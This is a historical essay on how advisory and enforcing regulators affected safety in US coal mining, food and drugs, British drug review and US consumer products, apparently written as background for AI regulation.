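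Training met little resistance, and it required no change in how a company dug coal. The Bureau taught first aid, rescue or firefighting to more than 50,000 miners in its first year, and by 1948 it had trained 1.7 million people. Its own staff had rescued nearly 100 men by mid-1914, and miners they had trained rescued more. This work saved lives, but few compared with an annual death toll of over 2,000.

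For its first thirty years the Bureau hardly used publicity against individual mines. In 1932 its field staff wrote 204 confidential safety inspection reports on mines and other sites, gave only 84 to the operators and published none. The Bureau also kept its disaster reports from the public until early 1940, when Secretary of the Interior Harold Ickes ordered their release after protests from the union. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners could name a company in an annual report, but the Bureau depended on the goodwill of the owners whose mines it wanted to enter. We can therefore learn about research and education from its early record, but little about what naming a dangerous mine might have achieved.

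### What happened to the death rate

In 1910, when the Bureau opened, 3.91 of every 1,000 American coal miners died at work, compared with 1.70 in England and 1.98 in Prussia. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, attributes the gap with Britain largely to mining methods. American coal was cheap and close to the surface, so companies left pillars of coal to hold up the roof and had miners work in separate rooms, where they blasted often and foremen seldom saw them.

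The table combines Breslin's figures with a 1940 rate from Canary Media's *Faulty equipment, poor training are main factors in Illinois coal mining deaths*. The per-worker rates for 1870 and 1914 are calculated from deaths per ton and tons per miner. The earliest figures cover only places that kept records.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 workers | Deaths per million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | about 5.9 | 13.47 |
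| 1910 | 3.91 | – |
| 1914 | about 3.2 | 4.78 |
| 1916–18 | – | 3.91 |
| 1931 | – | 3.31 |
| 1940 | 2.6 | – |
| 1942–45 | – | 2.04 |

Deaths per ton exaggerate how much safer mining became for each miner. Between 1870 and 1914 deaths per ton fell by 65 per cent, but the coal each miner dug in a year rose from 440 to 673 tons, so a miner's annual risk of death fell by only about 46 per cent. Most of that decline came before the Bureau existed. From 1910 to 1940, when the Bureau had no right to enter mines, the risk per worker fell by about a third.

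These totals mix two different dangers. Falls of roof and coal killed 23,260 miners between 1870 and 1913, more than any other cause. The rate barely changed, from 1.60 per 1,000 workers in 1870 to 1.69 in 1913. Deaths from explosions varied much more. Explosions caused about 4 per cent of deaths in 1887 and almost 30 per cent in 1907, though falls killed more miners even that year.

The choice of starting year therefore matters a great deal. The Bureau compared a death rate of 1.687 per 1,000 miners in 1907 with 0.432 in 1929, and Breslin credits much of the improvement to permissible explosives. Both rates are too low to include every cause of death, so they probably cover only explosions and blasting. 1907 was also an unusually deadly year. Fishback reports in *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* that large accidents killed 2.84 soft-coal miners per 10 million hours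 of underground work in 1906, 10.12 in 1907 and 2.70 in 1912. The rate had returned to its earlier level before the Bureau's advice could have changed many mines. The rate for small accidents fell only slightly, from 16.44 in 1906 to 15.64 in 1912.

The death rate from explosions does seem to have fallen afterward. From 1932 to 1939 it ranged between 0.68 and 3.23 per 10 million hours, according to the Russell Sage Foundation study, while Fishback's rate for large accidents between 1906 and 1912 never fell below 2.70. The two series don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is big enough to take seriously. Then in 1940 explosions on six days pushed the rate up to 4.84, undoing most of the industry's gain for that year.

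### Who deserves the credit

Aldrich gives most of the credit for safer American workplaces to accident compensation. Before about 1910, an injured worker had to sue and usually recovered little. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states made employers pay a fixed amount for every injury, and large firms then took an interest in guards, safety departments and training. But he found that compensation did much less for underground coal mining, because many coal companies were small and a small company paid nearly the same insurance premium whatever its accident record. The Russell Sage Foundation study was more critical, arguing that mine owners passed the cost on to their customers.

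Unions probably did more to reduce deaths. *Work Intensity and Worker Safety in Early Twentieth-Century Coal Mining* (2018) used data from about 500 mines and found that the union reduced deaths with little effect on the pace of work. It also estimated that working 10 per cent faster raised deaths by about 5 per cent. Miners were paid by the ton, and slowing down enough to prevent one death would have cost them about $400,000 in 1921 dollars, probably more than they would have chosen to pay. Many people at the time blamed careless miners, overlooking how much income miners would have lost by working more carefully.

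The states had inspectors and mining laws long before the Bureau did. A Bureau study of 1916 listed stricter state laws among the causes of the fall in deaths after 1907, alongside the Bureau's own campaigns. But Fishback, in a paper on state safety rules for mines and factories, found signs that manufacturers had sometimes shaped the rules to suit themselves and that enforcement was often poor.

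At the Nelms coal mine in Ohio, for example, miners asked the state and the Bureau in 1940 to investigate the mine together. The Bureau was willing if the state agreed, but the state did not. State inspectors visited instead, and on their last visit they found gas throughout the area where an explosion killed 31 men two days later. A spark from faulty electrical equipment set off the explosion. One inspector testified that he had stopped examining equipment months earlier, after the company's safety director told him that the law did not provide for it.

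Mechanisation reduced some dangers and added others. Strip miners worked in the open, with no mine roof above them. Machines also let fewer miners dig each ton, which lowered deaths per ton even where each miner's risk stayed the same. But underground, cutting and loading machines raised more dust and brought electric sparks closer to gas.

Aldrich finds that explosions were the one underground danger that clearly declined between the wars, and he credits technology that the Bureau developed. Compensation, unions and state inspection also applied to roof falls, so if they had caused the decline, deaths from roof falls should also have dropped. The Bureau had concentrated on explosions from the start, and it suspended its research on roof falls in 1933 for lack of money. This is decent evidence that its research saved lives, but weaker evidence that advice alone did, because some of the mines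 that used rock dust were in states that required it, and because owners had their own reasons to fear an explosion, which could wreck a mine.

### Centralia

For years, the state mine inspector Driscoll Scanlan repeatedly reported to the Illinois Department of Mines and Minerals that the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine, in southern Illinois, was dangerously dusty and could explode. *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) retells what the journalist John Bartlow Martin found when he later went through the department's files for Harper's magazine. The department's director had not seen Scanlan's first thirteen reports, though his deputy had read some. The department sent the company form letters agreeing with Scanlan, but the company neither made the changes nor replied.

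Federal inspectors arrived in 1942 under their new right of entry. They found the same violations and made the same recommendations, which the company also ignored. According to a review in Illinois Times of Hartley and Kenney's book *Death Underground* (2006), mine officials argued that they had a patriotic duty to keep up production and that the safety measures would take too much time and money.

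On 3 March 1946 four officers of the local union wrote to the governor, Dwight Green. They praised Scanlan and asked Green "to please save our lives" by making the department enforce the law before there was a dust explosion. Green later said that an investigating committee had told him the complaint sounded "a good deal worse than it really is". That May the federal government took over the country's soft-coal mines, including No. 5. According to newspaper accounts collected in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*, state and federal inspectors both recommended safety improvements in reports on the mine about a week before the explosion. A company officer said afterwards that the company had been working on the recommendations but could not do everything in a few days.

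At 3:26 p.m. on 25 March 1947, near the end of the shift, a blasting charge ignited coal dust while 142 men were underground. Burns and the force of the explosion killed 65 of them, and the poisonous gas it left killed 46 more. Three of the four men who had signed the letter were among the dead.

The explosion at the Centralia No. 5 mine was close to an experiment on the Bureau's advice. The Bureau's findings, reproduced in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*, show that the flame died out where it reached rock-dusted parts of the tunnels. But the company had stopped the rock dust 500 to 1,000 feet short of the coal faces and had put none in the rooms where men dug coal. It used permissible explosives, but it packed some of the holes with coal cuttings and lit the charges by fuse with the shift still in the mine. A survey of mines using rock dust and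 permissible explosives could have counted No. 5 as using both.

Centralia is only partly a case of inspectors who could only warn, though people often cite it as one. The dust and the blasting broke Illinois law as well as the federal code, so the state had a law to enforce. Federal inspectors had held temporary authority to close dangerous mines since 1946, but they left this one open when closing it could have prevented the explosion.

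One likely reason is that No. 5 did not stand out. John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, said that only two of the 3,345 mines inspected in 1946 fully complied with the federal code, according to *Centralia Mine Disaster*. Closing every mine in violation would have shut nearly the whole industry. No. 5 had also run in the same condition for years without exploding, which made "imminent danger" hard to recognise there.

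The inspectors also answered to the man who ran the seized mines. Julius Krug was both coal mines administrator and Secretary of the Interior, whose department included the Bureau. Lewis accused him of "criminal negligence" and demanded his removal, but President Truman refused. The Bureau also had to promote mineral production, and the Interior Department did not move enforcement out of it until 1973.

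The miners in most danger already knew about it, but like Massachusetts customers served by a single railroad, they had no good alternative. A young miner told Martin that he earned $13.05 a day, while the railroads paid eight or nine dollars and there was no other work nearby. Even if he had read every inspection report, he would still have had to work in the mine.

### Recommendations with and without orders

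In the first four and a half years after the 1941 law, mine operators carried out about 200,000 federal recommendations, or 35 per cent of the total, which implies that they left about 370,000 undone. The 35 per cent rate is a little unfair to the Bureau, because operators had had only weeks or months to act on the latest recommendations, and the war had left them short of men and materials. But it is far below the rates of over 80 per cent that the National Transportation Safety Board reports today.

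Lewis's figure makes the 35 per cent look even worse. Dust, gas and sparks cause explosions in combination, so a mine that fixes a third of its faults may be nearly as dangerous as before. In the *Smith No 3 Mine Explosion Report* (1943), the Montana company that owned the mine complained that federal investigators had not given it enough credit. It wrote that it had completed many of the Bureau's recommendations between a November inspection and the explosion.

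After Centralia, Congress tried relying on the states. The 1947 law asked them to report what they had done about violations that federal inspectors found. Of the 26 coal-mining states, 17 replied fully, two partly and seven not at all, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015).

Then came West Frankfort and the 1952 Act. Breslin lists what changed in its first year:

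- more than 2,300 mines installed main ventilating fans, and as many began checking for gas before each shift;
- more than 2,000 adopted systematic plans for supporting the roof;
- more than 1,500 used rock dust for the first time;
- more than 1,200 stopped using black powder.

No percentage is directly comparable with the 35 per cent, but the rock dust figure allows a rough comparison. If there were about 7,300 underground mines in 1950, as Forbes's numbers for a few years later suggest, then about 2,200 of them (29.7 per cent) used rock dust. The Bureau had taken nearly forty years of research and persuasion to reach that number, and the first year of the Act added two-thirds as many again.

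The Act covered only about 2,000 mines, fewer than the number that reportedly installed fans. If both figures are right, federal orders cannot explain all of the installations, because some were at exempt mines. The owners of those mines may have been frightened by the 119 deaths at West Frankfort, pressed by their own states, or convinced that the federal law would soon cover them too. But nothing comparable had followed the 111 deaths at Centralia, when the new law gave inspectors no power to issue orders.

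The effect on miners' overall safety is much harder to see. Coal mining's injury rate fell by 41 per cent between 1931 and 1950, from 89.9 to 53.3 per million hours worked, but by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 1970, to 42.6. The faster improvement came before the Bureau could give orders. The slower improvement afterwards is less surprising given that Congress had confined the 1952 Act to disasters, while most injuries happened to one miner at a time.

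On 20 November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and Congress passed the much stronger Coal Act the next year. LaborPress quotes a union spokesman who dates the real change in mine safety from that point. But the Bureau needed inspectors as well as legal authority. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that five of the Bureau's districts each made between 7 and 37 per cent of the health inspections the law required in 1971. The Bureau replied that it had put safety inspections first and that several districts were short of trained inspectors. In 1972 two of the districts made every required health inspection, but one still made only 18 per cent.

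## Agency histories: food and drug officials

The miners at Centralia knew their mine was dangerous but had no comparable work to go to. Publicity ought to work better for food and medicine, because a shopper who learns that one dairy puts formaldehyde in its milk can buy from another. Until 1906, the chemists of the US Department of Agriculture had little except publicity to work with. For the next 32 years, they could bring court cases over some products but could only warn people about many others, including all cosmetics.

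### Bulletins and feeding trials

In 1887 the department's chemists began publishing a bulletin, *Foods and Food Adulterants*, with separate parts on dairy products, spices, lard, canned vegetables and other groceries. They reported the adulterants they had found in samples, such as cottonseed oil in lard, and explained how other chemists could detect them. They had finished ten parts by 1902, but the bulletin seems to have made little impression on anyone except chemists. Junod (2002), in *Only the Brave Dare Eat the Fare*, describes the public as "lackadaisical at best" during nearly two decades of discussion about a federal food and drug law.

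Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist, got far more attention by feeding preservatives to people. In 1902 Congress funded a study of whether food makers should use preservatives and, if so, which ones and how much. That December Wiley began with twelve young volunteers, who ate in a basement dining room at the department. They agreed to eat nothing else, to measure the water they drank and to hand over their bodily waste for analysis. Six ate plain food while the other six ate food containing a preservative, and the groups swapped every two weeks, according to Indiana History Blog's *Dr. Harvey "Old Borax" Wiley and His Poison Squad*. Over almost five years, changing teams of volunteers tested borax, salicylic acid, sulphites, formaldehyde, sodium benzoate and copper salts.

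Wiley concluded that even small doses of borax disturbed the appetite and digestion if people took them for long enough. The volunteers also reported temporary ill effects from large doses of some other preservatives. These results turned Wiley against preservatives in general. He argued mainly that if the government let one manufacturer use a preservative, it would have to let them all. Since people eat food from many manufacturers, he reasoned, nobody could then control how much of it each person swallowed.

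The trials were weak evidence even for their time. Testing twelve healthy young men could reveal little about the effects on children or invalids. Wiley first hid the borax in butter, but the men guessed and began to avoid the butter, so he switched to capsules. The men then knew when they were taking borax, a serious flaw when the symptoms included poor appetite. As a group they finished in fine health, apparently because they ate regular, nourishing meals. Ira Remsen, a Johns Hopkins chemist, later led an attempt to reproduce the work and disputed some of Wiley's conclusions. ACSH, an advocacy group hostile to Wiley, calls his data a "hodgepodge of subjective commentary", which is harsh but has some basis. It also wrongly accuses him of withholding all his findings while the trials went on; the department published the borax results in 1904.

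The public remained interested in Wiley's work, and a Washington Post reporter named his volunteers the "Poison Squad". When Wiley refused to see reporters, they interviewed the cook through a basement window. Minstrel shows joked about the diners. Wiley's staff were amazed that people who had ignored food safety for years were suddenly arguing about it. The Secretary of Agriculture tried to stop the publicity and suppressed some of Wiley's reports, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, so Wiley gave many lectures instead.

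The bulletins were better chemistry than the feeding trials, but the trials had a much larger political effect. A regulator that depends on public attention may therefore be tempted to choose studies for their drama, and it can lose credibility if the findings do not hold up.

### What the 1906 Act allowed

Wiley spoke to women's clubs, consumer groups and journalists, who became key parts of the coalition for a federal law, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. State food officials joined because their own laws could not easily reach a factory in another state. Some food companies also wanted a law. Firms such as Heinz, whose sales relied on a reputation for purity, stood to gain if the government drove out cheap adulterated goods, and national firms preferred one federal rule to dozens of state ones. By 1913, food manufacturers were also seeking a uniform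 federal requirement for weights and measures because the variety of state laws alarmed them, according to FDA Consumer's *The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981).

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which depicted revolting conditions in Chicago meatpacking, came out in February 1906, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June. Newspapers had been covering Wiley's trials for more than three years by then. The trials probably made the law easier to pass, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the novel, the companies or the state officials.

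The Act prohibited the manufacture and interstate shipment of "adulterated" or "misbranded" food and drugs. Adulterated products included food with an added ingredient that could injure health, and drugs weaker or less pure than the seller claimed. A product was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or did not declare certain drugs such as morphine and cocaine. Officials could ask a court to seize illegal goods, and federal attorneys could prosecute the seller. The penalties were often trivial. When government chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment in 1916, they found mainly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

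Because the Act dealt mainly with ingredients and labels, a seller could comply by saying very little. Labels did not have to state a product's weight until 1913. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that misbranding covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not false promises about what it would cure. Congress extended misbranding to false claims about cures the next year, but only where officials could prove that the seller intended to defraud. The table compares the law before and after 1938, when a new Act replaced the 1906 one.

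| Product | What officials could do under the 1906 Act | What the 1938 Act added |
|---|---|---|
| Food with a harmful added ingredient | Seize and prosecute | Official standards for foods |
| Drug with a false promise of a cure | From 1912, seize and prosecute with proof of intent to defraud | No need to prove intent |
| Dangerous drug with an honest label | Warn | Seize and prosecute |
| New drug that nobody had tested | Warn | Keep it off the market until the company showed it was safe |
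| Cosmetics and medical devices | Warn | Seize and prosecute |

### The Chamber of Horrors

FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018) says that nobody wanted to admit the Act's problems until Wiley died in 1930, although regulators struggled with them daily. By then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had taken over enforcement. In 1933 its head, Walter Campbell, got permission to draft a complete replacement for the Act, and a bill went to Congress that year.

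To show Congress why it needed a new law, FDA officials assembled an exhibit of products they could do little or nothing about. One was Lash Lure, an eyelash and eyebrow dye that blinded some of the women who used it. It contained a poison that ulcerated the cornea, according to *The American Chamber of Horrors* (Burrows, Junod and Swann, 2018). The 1906 Act did not cover cosmetics. Another was Banbar, a worthless diabetes treatment that harmed people who took it in place of insulin. The government had taken its seller to court and lost because it could not prove that he meant to deceive anyone. The exhibit also included Radithor, a radium tonic that killed people slowly and painfully but whose label was truthful about the radium.

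Much of the exhibit showed how food sellers cheated customers, which was less frightening but easier to recognise. Visitors saw boxes with false bottoms, flavouring bottles shaped to look fuller than they were, and jars of chicken with the dark meat hidden behind the label. Eleanor Roosevelt toured the exhibit in 1933, and a reporter with her called it the "American Chamber of Horrors". The FDA later showed it at the White House and the Chicago World's Fair. Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter and the agency's first education officer, took leave to write a book with the same title. She explained the legal weaknesses of the 1906 Act and dedicated the book to the women's organisations campaigning for the bill.

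The exhibit persuaded "many companies to change their ways just to secure removal", according to the FDA's *The American Chamber of Horrors*, a chapter of the agency's own history. If so, publicity changed what firms did without a court order. But the agency was judging its own work, and the chapter doesn't name the companies or give their number. They were probably firms with a brand to protect and a cheap remedy, such as using a smaller box. The seller of Banbar had no such remedy, because he could not have sold his product if he had described it honestly.

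The worst drugs also stayed in use. Campbell said in 1937 that dinitrophenol, sold for weight loss, was still killing and blinding people years after it came on the market. Many buyers of such products had probably never seen the exhibit, and some who had may have trusted the advertisements more.

The exhibit did not get the bill through Congress either. The food industry's lawyers argued that its examples were unusual, and by the autumn of 1937, after four years of publicity, the bill was stalled. By then, however, the two sides had settled most of their arguments over the bill's contents, and the exhibit and the women's organisations may deserve part of the credit for that.

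### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had successfully used sulfanilamide, as a tablet or powder, against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Diethylene glycol made up 72 per cent of the liquid, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*.

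Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks with severe pain, and doctors had no antidote. The 1906 Act did not require animal tests or a search of the medical journals, though a few simple tests would have revealed the danger and the journals had already reported that the solvent could cause kidney failure.

On 11 October, the American Medical Association, a private body, heard of deaths in Tulsa. Its laboratory identified the poison, and it issued a warning through newspapers and radio. FDA headquarters learned of the deaths on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. By the time inspectors reached the company, it had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but had not told them that the product was lethal. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second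 set of telegrams saying the product might be dangerous to life.

The FDA then put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, with help from state and local officials. They went through order slips one at a time, 20,000 of them in one establishment. Many buyers had no name or address on record. One woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but when he asked how, she said she had thrown it out of the window. He found it unbroken in the alley, with enough left to kill a child.

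Searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist.

Since the sale was legal, the FDA needed another ground for seizing the stock. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none, so it was misbranded. The government made 25 seizures on that basis. If Massengill had called it a "solution", it would have broken no federal law. Campbell complained publicly that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge". Watkins killed himself, and the firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said of the deaths, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

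Ballentine thinks many more people would probably have died if the word "elixir" had not given the FDA its legal authority, but this may be too strong. Much of the search could have gone ahead whatever the drug was called. The medical association had broadcast its warning before FDA headquarters knew of any deaths, the company was already asking for its stock back, and state authorities jailed a Texas salesman until he said where his supplies had gone. But the FDA did need its legal authority to seize bottles from anyone who refused to give them up, and the company might have ignored the agency's demand for stronger telegrams if it had known the agency had no case.

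The warnings worked quickly once people knew what to look for, and they must have saved lives. But no official could have warned the first victims in time, because nobody outside the company had any reason to examine the drug before it went on sale.

### The 1938 Act

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. According to the FDA, the act gave it authority over cosmetics and medical devices for the first time and allowed it to act against any drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed.

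The deaths also changed the law's contents. According to Ballentine, Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy. It required a company to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could go ahead after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a slow or understaffed agency could still let a dangerous product through. Most of the arguments were over, so the bill might well have passed in some form without the deaths, but perhaps with no pre-market power.

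The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has most influence over a firm before the product goes on sale, when the firm needs something from the regulator. The elixir fits that argument. One animal study before the sale could have prevented every death, but the FDA needed nearly its whole field staff to recover the bottles afterwards.

The new power faced a hard test over thalidomide, a sleeping pill that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that doctors also gave for morning sickness. When an American firm applied to sell it in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety inadequate and knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users. The firm pressed her for approval in dozens of visits, but she kept refusing. In 1961 European doctors began reporting babies born without arms or legs, at least 10,000 of them by one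 estimate.

Some British observers thought no regulator could have prevented the thalidomide disaster, but Kelsey kept the drug off the American market without knowing that it caused birth defects. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* called it "most unlikely" that any control system of the time would have stopped thalidomide, since nobody was thinking about drugs that deform a fetus. Tests on the standard animals would not have revealed the danger either. Lord Taylor, a doctor, told Parliament that the drug harmed the embryos of rabbits but not those of dogs, cats, rats, mice or hamsters. Kelsey delayed the drug for other reasons, and by the time she might have run out of them, evidence of the birth defects had arrived from abroad. A British official who could only advise might have raised the same doubts, but the company could have gone on selling the drug while it looked for the answers.

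### Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs

After thalidomide, Britain tried a voluntary version of the same kind of review. A government advisory group recommended an expert committee without legal powers. Two members dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme might be ineffective, and the Pharmaceutical Society agreed with them. In April 1963 the government rejected this view and said that action should not wait for legislation (Hansard, 1963). The Committee on Safety of Drugs, under the Scottish physician Sir Derrick Dunlop, began work in January 1964. The licensing law that replaced the scheme took effect in September 1971, so Britain had more than seven years of review that it would otherwise have lacked.

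The committee looked at each drug twice. A company submitted its chemistry and toxicity tests before trying the drug on patients, and its trial results before putting it on sale. A separate subcommittee collected reports of harm that doctors sent in on yellow cards. The members were part-timers, mostly practising doctors. Even at the end of 1965, their full-time professional staff was only six doctors and three pharmacists.

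#### Why companies submitted their drugs

Companies had no legal duty to submit anything, but the industry promised to cooperate and seems to have kept its word. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) called the reason obvious, since the government would have to legislate if a company defied the committee. This threat was much more credible than the Board of Trade's threat to the railways, made while ministers kept saying they hoped to avoid legislating. Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, told the Commons in April 1966 that drug safety legislation was necessary and would come when Parliament had time (Hansard, 1966).

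Compliance also cost drug companies little because a responsible firm already had most of the data the committee wanted, whereas the railways had to rebuild signals and refit carriages. The committee took less than three months on average to allow a sale, which The Spectator said was far quicker than in any country with comparable controls. Its medical staff, most of whom had worked in industry, would telephone a company's medical director about a problem without waiting for a formal meeting.

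The committee also did not normally name the drugs that companies had submitted, so a rejected product caused no public embarrassment. It relied on private negotiation, backed by the prospect of a law, and hardly used publicity against companies. This was almost the opposite of the Massachusetts railroad commissioners' method.

#### What the committee decided

Most of the committee's cases were routine. According to Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety*, reformulations and mixtures of established drugs made up 90.6 per cent of submissions in 1969 and 88.4 per cent in 1970. The record gives results only for these products.

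| Outcome for reformulations and mixtures | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 633 | 425 |
| Rejected | 31 | 55 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 29 | 21 |
| Could not proceed, usually for lack of evidence | 75 | 88, including some still under consideration |

The committee approved 82 per cent of these products in 1969 and 72 per cent in 1970. The percentages imply that it received only about 80 other submissions a year. Those would have included the drugs with new active ingredients, which were the most likely to cause another disaster like thalidomide.

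These figures show that the committee was willing to refuse products, but not whether any company sold one after a refusal. Ministers reported full cooperation, and The Spectator, a warm supporter, wrote that the committee "hasn't made a single important boob". Outsiders would have found it hard to check for such sales because the names were secret.

#### What the archives reveal

*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) uses archives in several countries to study one of the committee's difficult cases. It also draws on the recollections of William Inman, the doctor who ran the yellow card scheme. Inman recalled that the first drug to come to his attention, which widened blood vessels, "quite obviously caused jaundice". He said that the company withdrew it without any pressure and that the committee kept the matter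 quiet.

Such records and recollections can show what officials knew, when they knew it, and what they asked a company to do. They can also reveal successes that the committee never announced, which a count of its public actions would miss. They are much weaker evidence of influence, since a company whose drug caused jaundice might have withdrawn it anyway for fear of lawsuits. Company papers might settle the question if they recorded the directors' reasons, but directors may write down the most respectable reason for a decision rather than the real one.

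Owen Wade, the deputy chairman of the subcommittee on harmful reactions, later argued that the secrecy hurt reporting, because publicity would have shown doctors why it was worthwhile. Doctors reported perhaps 10 per cent of the serious reactions they suspected, and an even smaller share of birth defects. A mother might get a drug from one doctor and, nine months later, take her baby to another who knew nothing about it. The government had set up the system because of a drug that caused birth defects, yet Inman himself thought the system's inability to detect such drugs had been an obvious flaw from the start.

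Primodos was a hormone pill that doctors gave women as a pregnancy test. If a woman bled after taking it, she was not pregnant. In 1967 a paediatrician, Isabel Gal, suggested in a letter to *Nature* that such pills might cause spina bifida. Inman agreed with her privately that they were "not essential", since laboratories could test urine instead. Yet 10 of 12 South Wales doctors in a newspaper survey were still using them in 1975, and the manufacturer, Schering, did not withdraw Primodos in Britain until 1978, after several other countries had acted. In 2017 an official British review concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects. Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues leave that question open and argue that regulators should have removed a possibly harmful drug when a safe substitute existed.

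The Primodos case does not support the argument against voluntary regulation very well, though it is sometimes cited for that purpose. Primodos had been on sale since 1950, so it never went through the committee's review of new drugs. The law that followed also exempted existing products at first. The government began a systematic review of old drugs only in 1975 and finished it in 1990. Primodos therefore stayed on sale for about seven years after British officials gained legal powers over medicines. Archival evidence suggests that officials' reluctance to act on a doubtful risk mattered more than a lack of power.

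#### The Medicines Act 1968

The committee lost its voluntary status for reasons other than failure. In its report for 1965, it said that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, thanks to the manufacturers' cooperation, but that the arrangements should have a permanent basis in law. Robinson quoted this when he introduced the bill in 1968, according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. The Spectator wrote that he had attacked the voluntary scheme when the previous government proposed it, and suggested that he also felt bound to replace it.

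The Act required a company to obtain a certificate before testing a new drug on patients and a licence before selling it. Ministers became the licensing authority, advised by expert committees. Ministers could consider a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety, but could not refuse a licence because of the drug's price. A company facing refusal could put its case to the experts, then to a new Medicines Commission, and could challenge the legality of the final decision in the High Court.

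Robinson said the bill would have been worse without four years of the committee's experience. He wanted to keep the committee's informal style, with the legal procedure in the background, and expected prosecutions to be rare. The Spectator complained in 1970 that he was replacing a cheap system that worked with "paperchasing humbug". But Dunlop agreed to chair the new Medicines Commission and assured doctors that it could be just as flexible.

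The argument continued after the Act came into force. Hartley and Maynard (1982), in a study from a publisher founded by the drug industry, reported delays to clinical trials and discussed a return to a voluntary scheme. By the time the study appeared, the government had cut those delays substantially by exempting suitable trials from needing a certificate.

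## Agency histories: consumer product safety

The US National Commission on Product Safety held public hearings and eventually named manufacturers, whereas Britain's drug committee worked in private and rarely named a product. Congress gave the US commission about two years, from 1968 to 1970, to study how well laws, industry standards and lawsuits protected people from dangerous household products. The commission's final report led to a permanent regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which has enforcement power but still relies heavily on warnings.

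The National Commission could subpoena witnesses and documents but could not order a company to change a product. Its chairman, Arnold Elkind, was a New York lawyer who represented injured people. The other six members included a product-testing director from Sears, a consumer columnist and Michael Pertschuk, chief counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Hearings built like trials

In his *Oral History Interview*, Michael Lemov, the National Commission's general counsel, recalled that he and three other lawyers planned the hearings. Each hearing opened with a victim. The lawyers then showed the product, if they could, and called on the industry to respond. They found most of their witnesses by working backwards from lawsuits, and reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post followed them around the country.

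At a hearing in Los Angeles, a paralysed man testified that he had struck his head on the bottom of a swimming pool. Pool industry representatives replied that he had produced no data showing that his injury was more than a freak accident. Lemov asked what data they had collected, and they had none. The exchange made a strong case for collecting injury data, but it did not show how dangerous pools were. Lawsuits have a similar limit, because they can establish that a product injured someone but not how often it does so.

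In October 1969 the National Commission was investigating fires in colour televisions but withheld the makers' names, according to *Color Television on Fire* (Beaver, 2023). One owner complained to Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, that the government was protecting "the alleged culprits", and asked which sets were dangerous so that he could protect himself. The National Commission reported in January 1970 that colour sets had about 40 smoke and fire incidents for every one in black-and-white sets.

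The manufacturers' trade association objected that naming companies put them at an unfair disadvantage and that the number of fires was "infinitesimal". *Comments of Sally Greenberg at the International Product Health and Safety Organization* (2012) gives a figure of 10,000 burned sets, which would be roughly one in 2,200 of the about 22 million colour sets Americans owned. The risk to any one owner was small, but a buyer who knew about it could easily have chosen another brand.

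Elkind called the television manufacturers to a meeting, and they agreed to develop a standard to make sets less flammable. Lemov thought Elkind might have hinted at a special report to Congress, and that threat may have helped. Some companies publicly promised to fix faulty sets, but when a Maryland man whose Sylvania set had caught fire asked for the same, the company put him through months of letters and made him supply a full service history.

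### What manufacturers changed

The final report named 16 product categories that included unreasonably hazardous models, and credited manufacturers with safer designs in five of them. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) reprints the report's summary and recommendations, along with Elkind's testimony.

| Product | Safer design that some makers adopted | Problem that remained in June 1970 |
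|---|---|---|
| Colour televisions | Transformers that would not burn | Some hazardous models |
| Rotary lawnmowers | Baffles | About 140,000 injuries a year |
| Glass doors and panels | Safety glass, which does not break into jagged pieces | About 150,000 injuries a year |
| Power tools | Double insulation against shocks | Some hazardous models |
| Wringer washing machines | A release for the rollers | Some hazardous models |

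The National Commission said that industry took "important steps for safety" after its hearings and that manufacturers often cooperated fully with even its mildest inquiries. But safety glass and double insulation already existed in 1968, so the hearings could at most have sped up their adoption.

Other dangerous products stayed on sale. Vaporisers still heated water to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit, and small children tipped them over and scalded themselves. Furniture polish that could kill a child was coloured like a soft drink and came in ordinary screw-cap bottles. Some toys that the National Commission had criticised in 1969 were still in shops, even though Congress had passed a law against dangerous toys that year.

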